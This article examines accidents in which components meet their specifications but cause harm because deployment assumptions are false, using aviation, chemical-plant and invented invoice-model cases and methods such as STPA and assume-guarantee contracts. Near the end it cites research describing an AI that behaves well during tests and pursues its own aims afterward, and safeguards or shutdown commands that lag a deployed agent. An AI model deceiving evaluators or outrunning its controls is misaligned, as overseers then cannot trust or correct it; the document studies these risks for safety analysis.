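# Harm from correct behavior under mismatched deployment assumptions

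## How a system can work correctly and still cause harm

Harm from correct behavior under mismatched deployment assumptions is a type of accident in which an automated system meets its specification but causes damage because the people or systems around it expected different behavior, often that of an earlier version. Such accidents have happened with rockets, aircraft, medical machines and trading software, and they can also happen when a company replaces one version of a language model with the next. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) compares AI development with industrial disasters such as Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. According to the paper, a basic finding of safety science is that an accident can happen even when no single component has failed.

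People disagree about whether to call such an event an alignment failure, a specification failure, or an integration failure. The choice matters because each name implies that a different party should have prevented the harm.

A system's *behavior profile* is what it does across the situations it encounters, whether or not anyone documented or promised that behavior. A *deployment assumption* is something about an automated component or its setting that the surrounding people or systems rely on being true. A case counts as harm from correct behavior when the component meets its specification, a deployment assumption is false, and the harm would not have happened if the assumption had been true. Few real cases fit this description exactly, because usually something also malfunctioned.

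### Malfunction, misuse and bad objectives

In a malfunction, the part departs from its specification, as when a sensor sticks or a programmer's error makes the code compute a wrong value. Philosophers have found the word hard to apply to software. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015), in *On malfunctioning software*, say that an artifact "dysfunctions" when it does not or cannot do its job, and "misfunctions" when it may do its job but at least sometimes has unintended bad effects. On their account, software as a type, rather than a particular copy, can misfunction in a limited sense but cannot dysfunction. The mismatch pattern is close to what they call misfunction. De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, scrutinize the stronger claim that every software failure without a hardware cause is a design error, and point out that it would give software engineers wider responsibilities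 than the makers of other artifacts have. Choosing whether to call a software failure a "malfunction" can therefore imply a view about blame.

Mismatch also differs from misuse, in which somebody attacks the system or uses it in a way its owner forbids. In a mismatch, everyone may be acting in good faith. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) gives the example of a door that opens with a password. It works in an office, where people keep their passwords to themselves. In a care home for the elderly, residents share passwords because they cannot remember them. Nobody is attacking the system and the program still meets its specification, but the door no longer keeps the wrong people out.

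Harm from mismatched assumptions is hardest to distinguish from harm caused by a badly chosen objective. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways in which AI could cause catastrophe, compares how behavior scores on what people want with how it scores on the criterion the system optimizes. Trouble arises when optimizing that criterion selects behavior that violates what people intended. A mismatched assumption can cause harm without any optimization, because a system that follows a plain rule can have one too. Still, some cases fit both descriptions. Kroll and colleagues recall a model for allocating health care that used past costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. One can call that a bad objective or a false assumption that spending tracks sickness.

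### Correct relative to a specification

A part is correct or incorrect only relative to its *specification*, the stated behavior it must show. The specification is meant to bring about a *requirement*, the result wanted in the world, but a part can meet its specification without bringing about that result. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) observes that the hardware may perform correctly and the software may satisfy its specification while the results are disastrous. *Dependability and its Threats* (Avizienis, Laprie and Randell) allows for this by defining service failure to cover both a system that does not comply with its specification and one whose specification did not adequately describe its function.

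Engineers check the two things separately. In *verification* they ask whether they built the system right, and in *validation* whether they built the right system. Easterbrook breaks each check into two questions:

- Verification: Does the program, on its computer, satisfy the specification? Does the specification satisfy the requirements, provided that the stated facts about the world hold?
- Validation: Did we find and understand all the relevant requirements? Did we find and understand all the relevant facts about the world?

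Verification can in principle be objective, and a machine can do some of it, but validation requires judgment because two competent people may disagree about what is true of the world. A program can pass every verification test even if one of the facts stated after "provided that" is false.

Kroll and colleagues are more pessimistic. In their view, both activities compare components with specifications, and neither generally shows how a complex system made of those components will behave in use. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because validation in Easterbrook's sense includes checking assumptions about the world and would catch a mismatch if done well. But it would catch only assumptions that were already false at the time of the check, not ones that became false later.

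### The formula

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave the relation its standard form in 1997, in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*. They write S for the specification, R for the requirements and K for domain knowledge, meaning the statements about the environment that the designers take to be true. The condition is

K, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that R follows from K and S by logic alone, with no further knowledge of the world.

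An elevator shows why K is needed. The controller can switch the motor and read a sensor at each floor, but it cannot directly measure the car's position. In Jackson's example, K consists of two facts about the shaft. When a rising car comes within 8.25 inches of a floor, the sensor there turns on, and when the motor stops, the car rises another 8 inches. A controller that cuts the motor as soon as the sensor turns on (S) therefore stops the car a quarter of an inch below the floor, close enough to what the customer wanted (R). Without those two facts, we could not work out from the controller's rule where the car would stop.

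Jureta (2015), in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*, quotes the five conditions under which Zave and Jackson consider the work on requirements complete. Two of them require proofs: that R follows from K and S, and that K and S do not contradict each other. The second proof is needed because anything would follow from a contradiction. For K, somebody need only have "checked informally" that each statement is true of the environment. The proof that R follows from K and S guarantees R only if K is true, so the guarantee depends on this informal check.

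The loss of Lufthansa flight 2904 at Warsaw on September 14, 1993, has become a textbook case of a mismatched deployment assumption. Easterbrook and, in course slides, Atlee, Berry and colleagues (2020) give a simplified account of it. Reverse thrust slows an airliner after landing but is dangerous in the air, so it should be available only on the runway. The software cannot directly sense whether the plane is on the runway, but it can sense pulses from the turning wheels.

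| Statement | Normal landing | Light touchdown on a wet runway |
|---|---|---|
| S: reverse thrust is available if and only if wheel pulses are on | true | true |
| K1: wheel pulses are on if and only if the wheels are turning | true | true |
| K2: the wheels are turning if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway | true | **false** |
| R: reverse thrust is available if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway | true | **false** |

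On a normal landing, the aircraft moves on the runway, its wheels turn, the pulses come on, and the pilot has reverse thrust. At Warsaw the aircraft touched down very lightly on a wet runway and its wheels did not turn, so K2 was false. Without turning wheels there were no pulses (K1), and without pulses there was no reverse thrust (S). The software did what its designers had specified, but R failed because the aircraft was moving on the runway and the pilot had no reverse thrust. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and caught fire, and two people died. The four statements simplify the accident, which Easterbrook notes had several causes.

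If the proof is sound and the machine meets S, then a failure of R means that something in K was false, so an investigator can look for the error there. Logic cannot settle who ought to have known that K was false.

Machine learning makes the first half of that inference harder to use. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, apply the same formula to trained models and note that S is often underspecified, because the model learns its behavior from data and nobody writes it out. They varied pedestrians and weather in a driving simulator to find scenes in which an automated braking system failed to brake. It failed for some children, who look small to the camera, for some people crossing from left to right, and in bad weather. They did not blame the system for every failure, and took one in extreme fog, for example, as a sign that the designers had not drawn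 the limits of K tightly enough. Whether a crash counts as a failure to meet the requirement therefore depends partly on what somebody wrote down beforehand about the conditions of use.

### An invented example: the duplicate invoices

In this invented example, a company uses a language model to approve 10,000 invoices a month, under the instruction "approve whatever matches an order". Fifty of the invoices are duplicates, second bills for something the company has already paid for, and they also match an order. Although no instruction mentioned duplicates, the old version of the model passed 40 of them to a clerk, who stopped them, and approved the other ten. Then the *developer*, the firm that builds and updates the model, releases a new version that follows the instruction exactly and approves all 50. The *deployer*, the company using the model, now pays 40 more duplicates a month, a total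 of 40,000 euros at 1,000 euros each.

Suppose that both versions handle the other 9,950 invoices correctly. The update then raises the number of invoices handled as instructed from 9,960 out of 10,000 to all 10,000, but it lowers the number handled as the company wanted, with each bill paid once, from 9,990 to 9,950. In those 40 cases a month, the old version's failure to follow the instruction had protected the company. A developer who tested the update against the instruction would have seen an improvement.

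The formula fits this case if we treat the clerk as the machine and the model as part of the environment, which K describes. Jackson treats the boundary between the two as relative. For the developers of an operating system's core, for example, the programs that run on top of it are environment. Let S be "the clerk stops every duplicate that the model forwards", K "the model forwards most duplicates" and R "the company pays few duplicates". After the update, the clerk still does S, but K is false and R fails. Jackson adds that K has to describe the environment as it will be once the system is running, and that changes in people's habits and skills are notoriously hard to predict. A clerk who has received 40 duplicates a month for a year has little reason to look for more.

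The three names now have something to apply to.

- In an *integration failure*, each part meets its specification, but the parts rest on incompatible assumptions and the whole is unsafe. On this description the model followed its instruction and the clerk dealt with everything that arrived, but the clerk's procedure depended on a habit that the new version does not have.
- In a *specification failure*, the stated behavior, or the stated conditions under which it suffices, is wrong or incomplete. On this description the instruction lacked a line telling the model not to approve a second bill for the same purchase.
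- In an *alignment failure*, the system acts against what its principals (the people it works for) want, for reasons that lie in the system itself, such as its aims or its disregard of evidence. On this description the new version had the same data from which the old one had picked out 40 duplicates, and it approved them although no company wants to pay twice.

Writers on AI draw these distinctions differently. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) uses the term integration failure for cases where a language model's output is consistent with its training but the layer around it, such as the prompts or the tool calls, is deficient. That wording already places the fault outside the model. The category also includes prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the model's input, though that is closer to misuse. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) instead extends "misalignment" to incidents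 that arise when a system is used in a context it is not suited for. On that usage, the invoice case would probably be misalignment whatever the model had noticed. Some of the disagreement is therefore about terms, but settling them would still leave open whether the fault lay in the model, in the instruction or in the arrangement between model and clerk.

The formula does not show which part is at fault. Bennaceur and colleagues list three ways to make it hold again: revise S, revise R, or restate the assumptions about the domain. The company could add a line about duplicates to the instruction, decide that a loss of 50,000 euros a month is tolerable, or give the model only invoices that another program has already screened. Any of these would work, so a successful repair does not show that the part repaired was at fault.

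### Four kinds of mismatch

Sometimes the setting changes around an unchanged part. Suppose the brake on Jackson's elevator wears until the car rises 12 inches after the motor stops, instead of 8. The controller still cuts the motor at the specified moment, but the car now stops 3.75 inches above the floor. The best-known real case is the Ariane 5 rocket, lost in 1996 with guidance software carried over from Ariane 4. Testing the part against its old specification will not reveal this kind of mismatch, because the part has not changed.

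In other cases, the part changes but the assumption about it does not, as with the invoices. Some people know about the change, but they are not the people who rely on the old behavior. Kroll and colleagues describe this happening with the Boeing 737 MAX, where a flight-control subsystem differed in key ways from the one on an existing military aircraft and nobody told the pilots.

In a third kind, by contrast, people rely on a change that has not happened. The invoice company might hear that the next version will catch every duplicate and reassign its clerk, while one of its offices still runs the old version. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital sent orders to the market through eight servers, one of which had never received the new code. In language-model systems, a company may revise its documents while the index from which the model retrieves them remains out of date. *Evaluation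 Blindness* lists this as a stale index and reports that such failures often go unnoticed for weeks.

The last kind arises when someone removes a protective layer. Suppose a second program used to block the ten duplicates a month that the old invoice model let through. Nobody in accounts ever saw a duplicate payment, so somebody concludes that the model catches them all and switches the second program off to save money. The company then loses 10,000 euros a month, even though the model's behavior profile has not changed. The makers of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine similarly dropped hardware safety locks that earlier models had, though the machine also had real programming errors, and Jackson classifies it under those errors.

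## The case for calling it an integration failure

In the invoice example, an inspector who checked the new model against its instruction and the clerk against the procedure would find nothing wrong with either. People who call the loss an integration failure conclude that the fault lies in the combination of the two. They draw on system safety, a branch of engineering that treats safety as a property of a whole system.

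### Accidents without a failed part

In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain the idea by contrast with weight. We can weigh a complex object by taking it apart, weighing the pieces and adding up the results, because each piece weighs the same alone as it does in the whole. Engineers long estimated danger in much the same way, by working out how often each part would fail and combining the figures. This is reasonable as long as the parts behave the same alone as they do in the system and do not affect one another indirectly. Leveson and Thomas think software has made many systems too complex for either condition to hold.

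Kroll and colleagues call safety an *emergent* property, meaning that it is easier to describe for the whole system than for each part. In AI, they argue, a model's scores on tests of fairness, robustness or alignment describe one component, so good scores are necessary but cannot establish that a product containing the model is safe. They also cite Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that failure is a "normal" behavior of a complex system, in the sense that the system could always have failed that way. The designers would probably have redesigned the system if they had foreseen the failure.

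Safety engineers call the results *component interaction accidents*. In a harmless example from the handbook, a rental company on the coast of Washington state had fitted its cars with an antitheft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When customers drove onto ferries and switched off their engines, the ferries' movement triggered the device. Ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

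In a similar accident with a worse outcome, a Tupolev airliner landing in Moscow in 2012 touched down so softly, in a crosswind, that the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not activate. Without their signal, the thrust reversers would not deploy. The pilots expected them to deploy as usual and quickly applied high engine power to stop sooner, which pushed the aircraft forward until it hit a highway embankment. Unlike in the Warsaw case, the pilots also acted on a false assumption about the automation.

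The fullest example in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Workers had replaced the catalyst pellets in a reactor and were warming it up with ethylbenzene, a liquid hydrocarbon. Earlier tests had shown that ethylbenzene did not react with the catalyst, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. This time the ethylbenzene and catalyst reacted and produced gas. Meanwhile, the liquid in a separation vessel rose past its limit, and an automatic protection system closed the line to the flare, where the plant disposes of waste gas, to keep liquid out. This also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief valves could lower it, and the reactor exploded.

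Leveson stresses that no safety device failed before the vessels burst at Moerdijk. The protection system did what its designers intended, and the false assumption was an old belief about a part that had changed. But the site had many other problems. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect hot spots, the operators had no training in starting up the plant, and managers had not assigned people with the qualifications that the site's own safety report required. Nobody properly followed Shell's procedures for managing change, although the new catalyst had already caused similar incidents, without an explosion, at other Shell sites.

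### Safety as a problem of control

Leveson's general account of accidents, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as keeping a system within constraints, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor. Losses occur when interactions among the parts violate a constraint because the system does not enforce it well enough.

*Controllers*, which may be people, programs, managers or regulators, do the enforcing. A controller sends *control actions* to the process it controls and receives *feedback* from it. It uses the feedback to build a *process model*, its picture of the state of that process, and uses this model to choose its next action. A controller can therefore reason well and still do the wrong thing if its model is out of date.

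At Moerdijk the operators turned up the heat when the reactor was already too hot. Their process model makes the action easier to understand. They thought the reactor was warming too slowly, had no display of how fast the temperature was rising, and took the alarms and pressure swings for a normal part of starting up. Like the designers, they believed that a runaway reaction was impossible. Leveson observes that most accident reports would label the operators' action a human failure and stop there.

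A process model may be wrong from the start, through poor training or a programming error, or become wrong later because feedback is incorrect, missing or late. When nobody tells the people downstream about an update, feedback is missing. Leveson holds that accidents usually follow a change, planned or not, and that most result from changes in the assumptions on which the design's safety depended. Leveson proposes writing those assumptions down during the hazard analysis and then watching for signs that one of them has stopped being true. At Moerdijk, this would have meant routinely checking for changes in the catalyst.

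### The four steps of STPA, applied to the invoices

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is the method that Leveson and Thomas teach for finding such problems before an accident. It has four steps.

The analyst first decides what the analysis should prevent. A *loss* is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, and a *hazard* is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. For the invoices, the loss is that the company pays money it does not owe, and the hazard is that a second bill for the same purchase has been approved for payment. The handbook warns against naming a component in the hazard. "The model misses a duplicate" would be a bad choice because it assigns fault before the analysis has begun. Reversing the hazard gives a safety constraint: the company must not approve a second bill for the same purchase. A further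 constraint is that if the company does approve one, somebody must notice and stop the payment.

The next step is to draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they get. The developer controls the model by releasing new versions. A finance manager at the company controls the model through the instruction and the clerk through the procedure. The model controls payments by approving invoices or holding them for the clerk. The clerk can stop payments but sees only the invoices that the model holds. The diagram shows no channel through which the developer would tell the clerk or the manager that the model's behavior has changed.

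In the third step, the analyst asks how each control action could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas list four ways, which are easy to apply to the action "hold this invoice for the clerk".

| How a control action can be unsafe | In the invoice example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not provide it when needed | The model approves a duplicate without holding it |
| The controller provides it and thereby causes a hazard | The model holds so many proper invoices that the clerk rushes and lets duplicates through |
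| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The model holds the duplicate after the company has paid |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The hold expires before the clerk has looked at the invoice |

The update makes the first of these happen 40 more times a month. The analyst records the action as unsafe even though the model followed its instruction, because "unsafe" here means it leads to the hazard in that context. The handbook explicitly tells analysts not to assume that the specified functions are safe or correct.

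The last step is to work out why the unsafe action might occur and why nobody would correct it. The instruction did not mention duplicates, and the clerk still believed that the model held most of them. The empty tray did not correct this belief, because it would look the same whether suppliers had stopped sending duplicates or the model had stopped holding them. Any check by the manager would have shown the new version following the instruction more often than the old one had. Each explanation suggests a different safeguard. For example, someone could count the held duplicates each month and investigate if the number drops from 40 to zero.

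It is harder to know how often an analysis like this would catch a problem that other methods miss. Leveson describes a 2022 comparison with HAZOP, a long-established method in which a team goes through a plant looking for deviations such as "no flow" in a pipe. An experienced HAZOP team had examined a carbon dioxide removal system at a fertilizer plant before startup and produced 436 actions, but missed the need to cut off a gas supply valve when another unit shut down. That omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A separate team, which knew nothing about the fire and had only the information available before startup, applied STPA to the same system and found the cause with fewer than half the people and in less than half the time.

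This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from a single plant. HAZOP had already missed the fire, so STPA could not have done worse on that incident. Leveson, who has an obvious stake in the method, writes that scientific comparisons in the process industry are only beginning.

### STPA applied to frontier AI

Researchers began applying the method to the most advanced AI systems in earnest in 2025. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) concluded that the method can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss. The paper also describes a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found a set of defects. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

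*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) studies a simple arrangement in which people control a system that contains an AI. It lists ways the controllers' process model can be wrong. People may underestimate the AI and choose safeguards suited to a weaker system, or overestimate it and rely on it for something it cannot do. An update may change the AI, or its surroundings may change until its past behavior is a poor predictor of what it will do. The clerk's mistake was to rely on the model for something it no longer did.

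Following Leveson, Barrett and colleagues add that controls often decay before anything goes wrong. People grow complacent, their process models go out of date, and eventually some event exposes several weaknesses at once. Barrett and colleagues consider it a mistake to repair only what that event exposed. By this reasoning, adding a line about duplicates to the instruction would stop the present loss, but the next update could remove some other behavior the company unknowingly relies on.

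The proposal closest to the mismatch problem comes from Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They analyze an imaginary AI company, pieced together from public documents, whose engineers let an AI agent write code for the company's own systems. One of their eight hazards is that the safeguards do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy of the deployed model. They derive two constraints from it:

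- The safeguards must at all times be adequate to the model that the company has actually deployed.
- If the model exceeds what the safeguards can handle, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model.

"The system" here means the company, including its staff and tools. The second constraint makes noticing a mismatch a separate duty. Testing only the model or only the safeguards cannot show that a company meets this constraint, because it concerns how well the two fit together. If integration failures are a real category, we would expect to find requirements like this.

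In another of their scenarios, a shutdown command arrives after the agent has done damage, because the approval procedure took too long or the warning was still in a queue. Everyone may have followed the rules, and every component may have worked.

Carlucci and colleagues describe the effect of an update most directly when discussing a different technique, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which analysts use to look for harm that arises when ordinary variations in several activities coincide. A new model can change the agent's behavior overnight while the monitoring remains tuned to the old one. The problem can also develop more slowly, as nobody revises the model's standing instructions after an upgrade, staff remove alarms that never catch anything, and the same few reviewers face more and more code. Each of these decisions can be sensible by itself, but together they weaken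 all the controls at once.

So far these are hypotheses about AI companies. Carlucci and colleagues did not have the internal data to confirm any of them, and they used language models to propose some. They also acknowledge that other analysts could derive a different control structure and different hazards from the same documents.

### How often it happens

Incident records might show how common such failures are. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of more than 1,200 harms and near misses. Hoffmann first used more than 200 incidents that CSET had already studied to derive six ways AI causes harm. Three are intentional (harm by design, misuse and attacks on AI systems) and three are unintentional (AI failures, failures of human oversight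 and "integration harm").

CSET had not chosen those incidents at random, so Hoffmann classified a random sample of 200 from the database. AI failures, which include errors, malfunctions, declining performance and biased output, were by far the most common mechanism and played a part in 89 incidents. One incident can involve several mechanisms. The AI failed in a large share of the reported AI harms, which is a useful corrective to the system-safety literature's emphasis on accidents that happen without a failed component.

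Hoffmann uses the term "integration harm" for cases where an AI system works as intended and nobody attacks or misuses it, but it does damage in the setting where it is deployed. One example is ShotSpotter, a gunfire detection system that the Chicago police rolled out in 2016. According to a 2024 evaluation, it led to about 70 dispatches a day over the next six years, twice the number before. Officers took longer to set out for emergency calls, arrived later and were less likely to make an arrest.

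This category is wider than harm from mismatched deployment assumptions. In Chicago, a new task took officers away from an old one, and Hoffmann does not report that any belief about the detector had become outdated. If we said the police had falsely assumed they had enough officers for the extra work, nearly every side effect would count as a false assumption. Starbucks fits even less well. Its scheduling software assigned shifts according to predicted customer traffic, and workers ended up with irregular hours at short notice. The company had not accounted for their need for predictable schedules, which looks more like a badly chosen objective.

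The category may also be too narrow. Hoffmann defines failures of human oversight as failures of a human and a machine working as a team, and someone could easily classify the invoice case that way because the clerk was supposed to catch duplicates. Even a reliable count of integration harms would therefore not measure how often the mismatch pattern occurs.

The database depends on what journalists report, so Hoffmann expects it to overrepresent striking incidents and suspects that it underrepresents integration harm. A company that makes 40 duplicate payments a month is unlikely to make the news and may not even know about them.

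### Does the developer escape blame?

Calling an accident an integration failure is convenient for a developer whose model met its specification, because the developer can say that the fault lay in how the parts were combined and that the customer combined them.

Kroll and colleagues observe that organizations often push difficult decisions down to operators and users, who then take the blame for outcomes they had little power to prevent. They borrow the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs responsibility the way the front of a car absorbs a collision. If a medical chatbot recommends a drug that a patient should not take, the blame goes to the nurse who was given the job of checking it. Elish makes a similar point about the crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way that its certification recognized, so only the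 pilots were left to blame. In the invoice company, the clerk would be the obvious person to blame.

Defenders of the view can answer that a proper analysis leads to more of the responsible parties. Leveson assigns responsibility, authority and accountability to every controller, including managers. The Moerdijk analysis covers the operators, the plant's designers, Shell's managers and the inspectors who accepted behavior from the company that they might have treated as violations. Carlucci and colleagues likewise looked for the people behind each control that AI companies describe in public, but could not find a named owner for several important ones, including the authority to pause or restrict a model and the reporting of incidents. The owners may exist inside the companies, but outsiders cannot hold them to account, which is a more specific complaint against developers than saying that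 a model misbehaved.

In the invoice case, only the developer could compare the two versions before the release. An analyst could reasonably make the developer responsible for checking for changes in behavior and announcing them, and the company responsible for reviewing its procedures after each announcement, with neither task falling to the clerk.

This answer depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. Leveson and Thomas recommend including the parts over which the system's designers have some control. A company that analyzed its own invoice process would probably leave the developer outside, as part of the environment. Carlucci and colleagues drew their boundary around the developer, which leaves its customers outside. Two organizations could each do a careful analysis that assigns nothing to the other, and neither analysis would include the mismatch between them. The method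 also can't show how the developer and the company should divide the loss of 40,000 euros a month, only that both could have prevented it.

### Can any accident be redescribed this way?

A more basic objection is that the label could apply to any failure. When a valve sticks, one can always say that the plant had no check for stuck valves, and so reclassify the broken part as a control problem.

Barrett and colleagues give critics better examples. Under inadequate process models, they list an AI that has learned a different goal from the one its makers intended, and another that behaves well during tests and pursues its own aims afterward. The people in charge misunderstand the AI in both cases, but in the second they do so because it deceived them, which most people would call an alignment failure. If the same diagram fits both an honest misunderstanding and a deliberate deception, we cannot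 use it to determine which one happened.

Leveson and Thomas would accept much of this. They say that STAMP omits no causes and also covers ordinary component failures. It is a guide to finding causes and was never meant to sort accidents into kinds. The definition of an integration failure does sort them, because it requires each part to meet its specification. The invoice model meets its specification, but a stuck valve does not, and neither does a deceptive AI if its specification calls for honesty. The label therefore excludes many accidents, and being able to draw a control structure for an accident is no evidence that the label applies.

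The definition depends heavily on the specification. A part with a very brief specification will meet it almost whatever the part does, and the instruction to the invoice model was a single line. Leveson also attributes most software-related losses to errors in the requirements, including wrong or incomplete assumptions about how the controlled system works. By that account, the company's mistake was already in what it asked the model to do.

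## The case for calling it a specification failure

The invoice model's instruction, "approve whatever matches an order", also covered duplicate invoices. People who call the loss a specification failure think we don't need a theory of interacting parts to explain it, because the company wrote the wrong instruction and nobody wrote down the condition that had made it harmless.

When a program does not match its specification, engineers normally change the program. *A logical framework to model software development by multiple agents* (2022) contrasts this with science, where scientists must revise or abandon a theory that does not match the world. The paper adds that a specification can itself be incorrect or unrealistic, in which case the specification needs revising. The old invoice model deviated from its instruction 40 times a month. The developer followed the usual rule and corrected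 the model, but on this view the instruction needed correcting.

### Contracts between parts

Engineers use *assume-guarantee contracts* as a standard way to record a promise and its conditions. A contract is a pair C = (A, G), where A contains the assumptions about a part's surroundings and G contains what the part guarantees when those assumptions hold. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023) defines an *environment* of the contract as anything that satisfies A, and an *implementation* as any part that delivers G in every such environment. If A is false, the part can do anything and still count as a correct implementation. The assumptions play the same role as K, the domain knowledge in the formula K, S ⊢ R, except that each part has its own list.

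Let d be the number of duplicate invoices that arrive in a month, a the number the model approves, and p the number the company pays.

| | Assumption (A) | Guarantee (G) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | None | The model approves every invoice that matches an order, so a = d |
| Clerk | The model approves at most ten duplicates a month: a ≤ 10 | The company pays at most ten duplicates a month: p ≤ 10 |
| Model and clerk together | At most ten duplicates arrive in a month: d ≤ 10 | p ≤ 10 |

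The last row follows from the other two by the rule for combining contracts in *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026). Each part's guarantee depends on its own assumption, but one part's guarantee can help satisfy the other's assumption. The number a passes only between the model and the clerk, so it should not appear in the combined contract. Because the model guarantees that a = d, the clerk's assumption that a ≤ 10 becomes an assumption about the suppliers, d ≤ 10. The combined contract is valid but useless to this company because its suppliers send 50 duplicates a month.

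The two contracts conflicted from the start, but the conflict stayed hidden because the old version broke its guarantee 40 times a month. If the company had written down the clerk's assumption, anyone comparing the first two rows could have seen, without running the new version, that a model that kept its guarantee would make the assumption false. Changing the guarantee to "approves every invoice that matches an order not yet billed" would remove the conflict, because *a* would then be zero however many duplicates arrived.

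Contracts also help settle who is responsible for a failure. The maker of the part is responsible if the assumptions hold but the guarantee fails, and whoever supplied the surroundings is responsible if a stated assumption fails. But if nobody stated the assumption, neither could have known what to preserve, so responsibility naturally falls on whoever wrote the incomplete contract.

### When a new part may replace an old one

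An update replaces one part with another. Liskov and Wing, in *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* (1994), worked out when this is safe in object-oriented programs, where code written for one type of object may receive an object of a more specialized type. They require that any property one can prove from the original type's specification also hold for objects of the replacement type, which they call a *subtype*.

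Checking that the parts fit together is not enough. A stack returns the item added last and a queue returns the item added first, but both can have a "put" operation that takes a number and a "get" operation that returns one. Either could replace the other and still pass a check of input and output types, but a program written for a stack would probably go wrong with a queue.

Liskov and Wing therefore add conditions on behavior:

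- **Inputs.** The new part must work in every situation in which the old specification allowed a call. In symbols, pre(old) ⇒ pre(new).
- **Outputs.** Whatever the new part does must be something the old specification allowed, so post(new) ⇒ post(old). The new part also may not report kinds of error that the old one never reported.
- **Changes over time.** If the old specification ruled out some change, such as a container altering its capacity, the new part must not make that change either.

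In terms of contracts, a replacement may assume less and guarantee more than the original, but it may not assume more or guarantee less. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007) calls this relation *dominance*.

Liskov and Wing's main example is a "bag", a container whose "get" operation may remove any item. A stack can replace a bag because a bag is allowed to remove the newest item. Suppose a programmer uses a container specified as a bag but implemented as a stack, and comes to rely on getting the newest item first. If somebody later substitutes a bag that picks items at random, the program breaks even though the substitution is legitimate.

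The clerk is in the same position as that programmer. The instruction did not specify that the model would hold duplicates, so under Liskov and Wing's test the new model can replace anything that met the instruction. The clerk's procedure has not changed. Defenders of the specification view conclude that only the instruction needs correcting, because it omitted the one property the clerk needed.

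The rule covers only *safety properties*, which state that nothing bad happens, and it presupposes a specification precise enough to support proofs. An English instruction to a language model is not that precise, and the model may respond differently to the same invoice on different days. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) describes one adaptation, Bhardwaj's *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, which defines contract satisfaction probabilistically and bounds behavioral drift. Such a contract might require the invoice model to hold at least 80 percent of duplicates. The old version would have barely passed, and the new one would have failed.

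### Assumptions that nobody writes down

Even competent engineers often leave assumptions unstated. In *Architectural Mismatch*, Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (1995) describe building Aesop, a system for generating software design tools, from four existing parts: a database, a toolkit for graphical interfaces and two communication mechanisms. Other projects had used all four successfully. The team expected to need six months and one person-year. The first prototype took two years and nearly five person-years, and it was sluggish.

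The team traced almost all of the trouble to conflicting assumptions about the system the parts would belong to. Three of the packages were written on the assumption that their own event loop, the code that waits for something to happen and reacts, would be in charge. The database was designed for tools that worked independently, so it treated simultaneous access as a conflict and locked tools out. Aesop's tools were supposed to cooperate by handing work to one another, and those locks could have left them waiting for each other forever, so the team had to write its own transaction manager.

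Garlan and his coauthors called this *architectural mismatch*. They sorted the assumptions into four groups, about the components, the connections between them, the overall structure and how programmers build the system. Engineers almost never documented such assumptions, and Garlan's team thought engineers lacked even the vocabulary to do so. The team's first recommendation was to make the assumptions explicit. They conceded that documentation would not eliminate mismatches, but thought it would let designers find them earlier. Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom still considered mismatch an important concern when they returned to the subject in 2009.

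Aesop could also support the integration view, since each part worked and the parts conflicted. The two sides disagree about whether an undocumented assumption is already a defect in a part's specification before anyone combines that part with others. Aesop's mismatches were obvious because the parts would not run together without major changes, whereas the invoice system keeps running and loses money with no obvious sign of failure.

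Newer evidence comes from *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which examined 496 places in 40 popular open-source agent systems where the program calls a language model and acts on the reply. For each place, one AI agent worked out what the contract should contain from a description of the task, without seeing the code. Another extracted the contract that the code implemented. Human reviewers checked each step.

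At 82 percent of the call sites, the program made some check both before and after the call, but only 5.3 percent satisfied the whole expected contract, and 63 percent of the expected constraints were unmet. Codewhale, a coding agent, ran the code in any reply that contained a certain kind of code block. It checked that the reply contained code but not that anyone had approved running it, and it did not provide the isolation described in its documentation.

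Weng and colleagues rank constraints by how a program enforces them. The weakest are requests in the prompt, like the invoice company's instruction. Stronger ones are checked in code, and the strongest are those the model cannot violate. The company could ask the model to hold duplicates, have a program reject a second bill for the same purchase, or build a payment system that closes each order once the company has paid for it.

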